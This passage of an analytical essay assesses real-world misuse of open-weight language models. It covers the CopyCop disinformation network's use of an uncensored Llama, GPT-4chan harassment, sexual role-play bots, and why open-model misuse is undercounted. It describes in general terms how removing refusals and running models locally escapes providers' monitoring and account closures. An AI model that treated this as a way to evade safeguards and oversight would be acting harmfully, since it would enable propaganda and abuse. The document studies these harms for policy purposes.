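The clearest known case of harm with open weights is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites that other researchers call Storm-1516. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future identified at least 200 new sites that year, in addition to 94 aimed at Germany's election in February. Most posed as local news outlets in France, the United States and other countries. Others belonged to an invented fact-checking organisation that published in languages including Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The company considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from a Russian think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

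There is good evidence that CopyCop runs its own model. In a French television interview, Dougan showed a script that starts Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, and claimed not to rely on commercial services. A website linked to Dougan had a login page for software for chatting with such models. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU paid for the servers.

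There is less evidence about which model CopyCop used. Recorded Future says in its summary that CopyCop is likely using two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but its detailed analysis supports only the claim that CopyCop may be using one of them. Dougan had mentioned an uncensored Llama at a round table in Moscow. An article on one of the sites included stray model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, and Recorded Future looked for the Llama version with the closest cutoff. It then named the two most popular uncensored variants, but their popularity is only a reason to suspect them and doesn't show that CopyCop used either.

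Dougan's choice has a drawback, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. CopyCop's articles sometimes include sentences that the model addressed to its user. One supposed exclusive about a Russian attack ended with a note that the text was a clear and concise rewrite. A better model hosted by its owner would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the owner could close the account and tell the public. Dougan also complained that no existing model was very good at amplifying Russian news, and he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune a Western model on.

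CopyCop also weakens an argument people had made since 2019 for publishing weights, that governments can train their own models. Russia's military intelligence agency could presumably have afforded to train one, but it seems to have paid for servers to run a small model that Meta gave away, which fits Musser's cost estimates.

### How far the propaganda reached

Most of CopyCop's synthetic articles are rewritten news stories that make a fake newspaper look real until the operators need it to publish a false story. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or received any mention on social media by September 2025. The false stories use forged documents, faked videos and actors posing as whistleblowers, and friendly influencers spread them.

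Some of those stories reached a large audience. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, counted 34 false claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and February 2026, with 274 million views in total, an average of about 8 million each. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories regularly spread across several social media platforms and have entered mainstream political debate.

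View counts do not measure how many people believed a story, or how many would have seen it without the synthetic articles around it. Russia's Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 US election without a language model. Its staff of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Researchers still disagree about whether the campaign changed anything. A language model lets a similar operation use fewer writers, but it does not supply the influencers.

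The network remained active in 2026. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes an attempt to undermine confidence in those countries' ability to defend themselves. In November, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirm the think tank's funding. They also show that a man whom earlier press reports link to a GRU sabotage unit regularly sent proof of payment for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. The operation therefore started before Meta published Llama 3 in April 2024.

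*Generative propaganda* tests more directly what AI adds, by comparing a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using generative AI. It reports that the site then produced more disinformation on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones, much as in the earlier experiment with GPT-3. In both cases the propagandist gained volume without losing quality, which is what OpenAI had feared in 2019. But a comparison over time at one site cannot fully separate the effect of AI from that of extra money or staff, and the survey gave participants articles that they might not have come across online.

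Groups linked to the Russian state also use hosted models. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) reports that Google's security researchers found Russian hacking groups extensively using tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini to develop malware, set up infrastructure and write lures. These groups often time their attacks to coincide with influence campaigns. They evidently accept the risk of losing their accounts, so monitoring by the models' owners has not driven all such users to open weights.

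### Harassment and sexual role-play

The best-documented case of automated abuse is still GPT-4chan, the 2022 forum bot, which ran on open weights. Most harassment is harder to trace, because a victim insulted by an unknown account cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the message. Even an increase in harassment would not show that language models were responsible, since people can write insults quickly without help.

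Sexual role-play leaves even fewer traces. People have built chatbots for it on LLaMA, and much of this is adult fiction that harms nobody. The senators' evidence about obscene material involving children came from ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already caught people using GPT-3 for racist role-play. Demand for forbidden role-play therefore did not depend on open weights, but open weights let people continue in private after a company cut them off.

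Open weights probably make more difference to this kind of misuse than to spam or fraud. A phishing email often looks innocent, so a hosted model may write thousands of them for a criminal without its owner noticing. A request for a sexual story about a child is recognisable from its content, so a company can refuse it and close the account, but it can't do this when someone runs a model at home. Such a story does much less direct harm than a fraud, though, unless the person shares it or uses the model to write to a real child.

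Kapoor and colleagues did find considerable added harm from open-weight image models, which are a different technology. People used these models to make fake sexual pictures of real people.

### What nobody can count

Nobody has records of what people do with a model after downloading it. Download figures show how often people downloaded a file, but not who they were or what they used it for.

Published cases therefore overstate how much criminals use hosted models compared with open ones. Suppose that 500 criminal groups use hosted models and 500 use open ones. If companies catch 40% of the groups on hosted models, and 2% of those on open models reveal themselves by mistake, the public will hear of 200 cases with hosted models and 10 with open ones. Criminals would appear to prefer hosted models by 20 to 1, even though they used both equally.

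The known cases with open weights fit this pattern. WormGPT's seller advertised it, and Yannic Kilcher announced GPT-4chan in a video. Dougan talked about his models in public and published articles that still contained the models' remarks. A careful operation that read its text before posting would have left researchers much less evidence. Police seizures and leaks may reveal more, but they come years later and cover only the groups that happen to be caught or exposed.

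In March 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor said they would reconsider their support for open release if criminals began to use language models in real attacks, or if open models enabled more misuse than ChatGPT did. Criminals have since used language models in many real attacks, but the available records are not enough to determine whether open models enabled more of them than hosted models did.

| Harm | Did it grow? | Did offenders use open-weight text models? | Would a hosted model have served as well? |
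|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | The machine-written share did, but phishing counts barely moved in 2025 | Unknown, since detectors do not identify the model | Yes |
| Fraud | Reported losses rose by about 26% in 2025, and AI's part in this is unclear | Yes, reportedly in WormGPT and probably in one successor | Usually, because phishing requests can look innocent |
| Disinformation | Output grew, with unclear effects on opinion | Very likely, in CopyCop | For the writing, yes, but the owner could have closed the account |
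| Harassment | Hard to tell, because victims cannot see what wrote a message | Yes, in GPT-4chan | Less well, because abuse is easier to recognise |
| Sexual abuse material in text | Hard to tell, because people can produce it in private | People built sexual role-play bots on LLaMA, but it is unclear how many depict abuse | Less well, because companies can refuse such requests |
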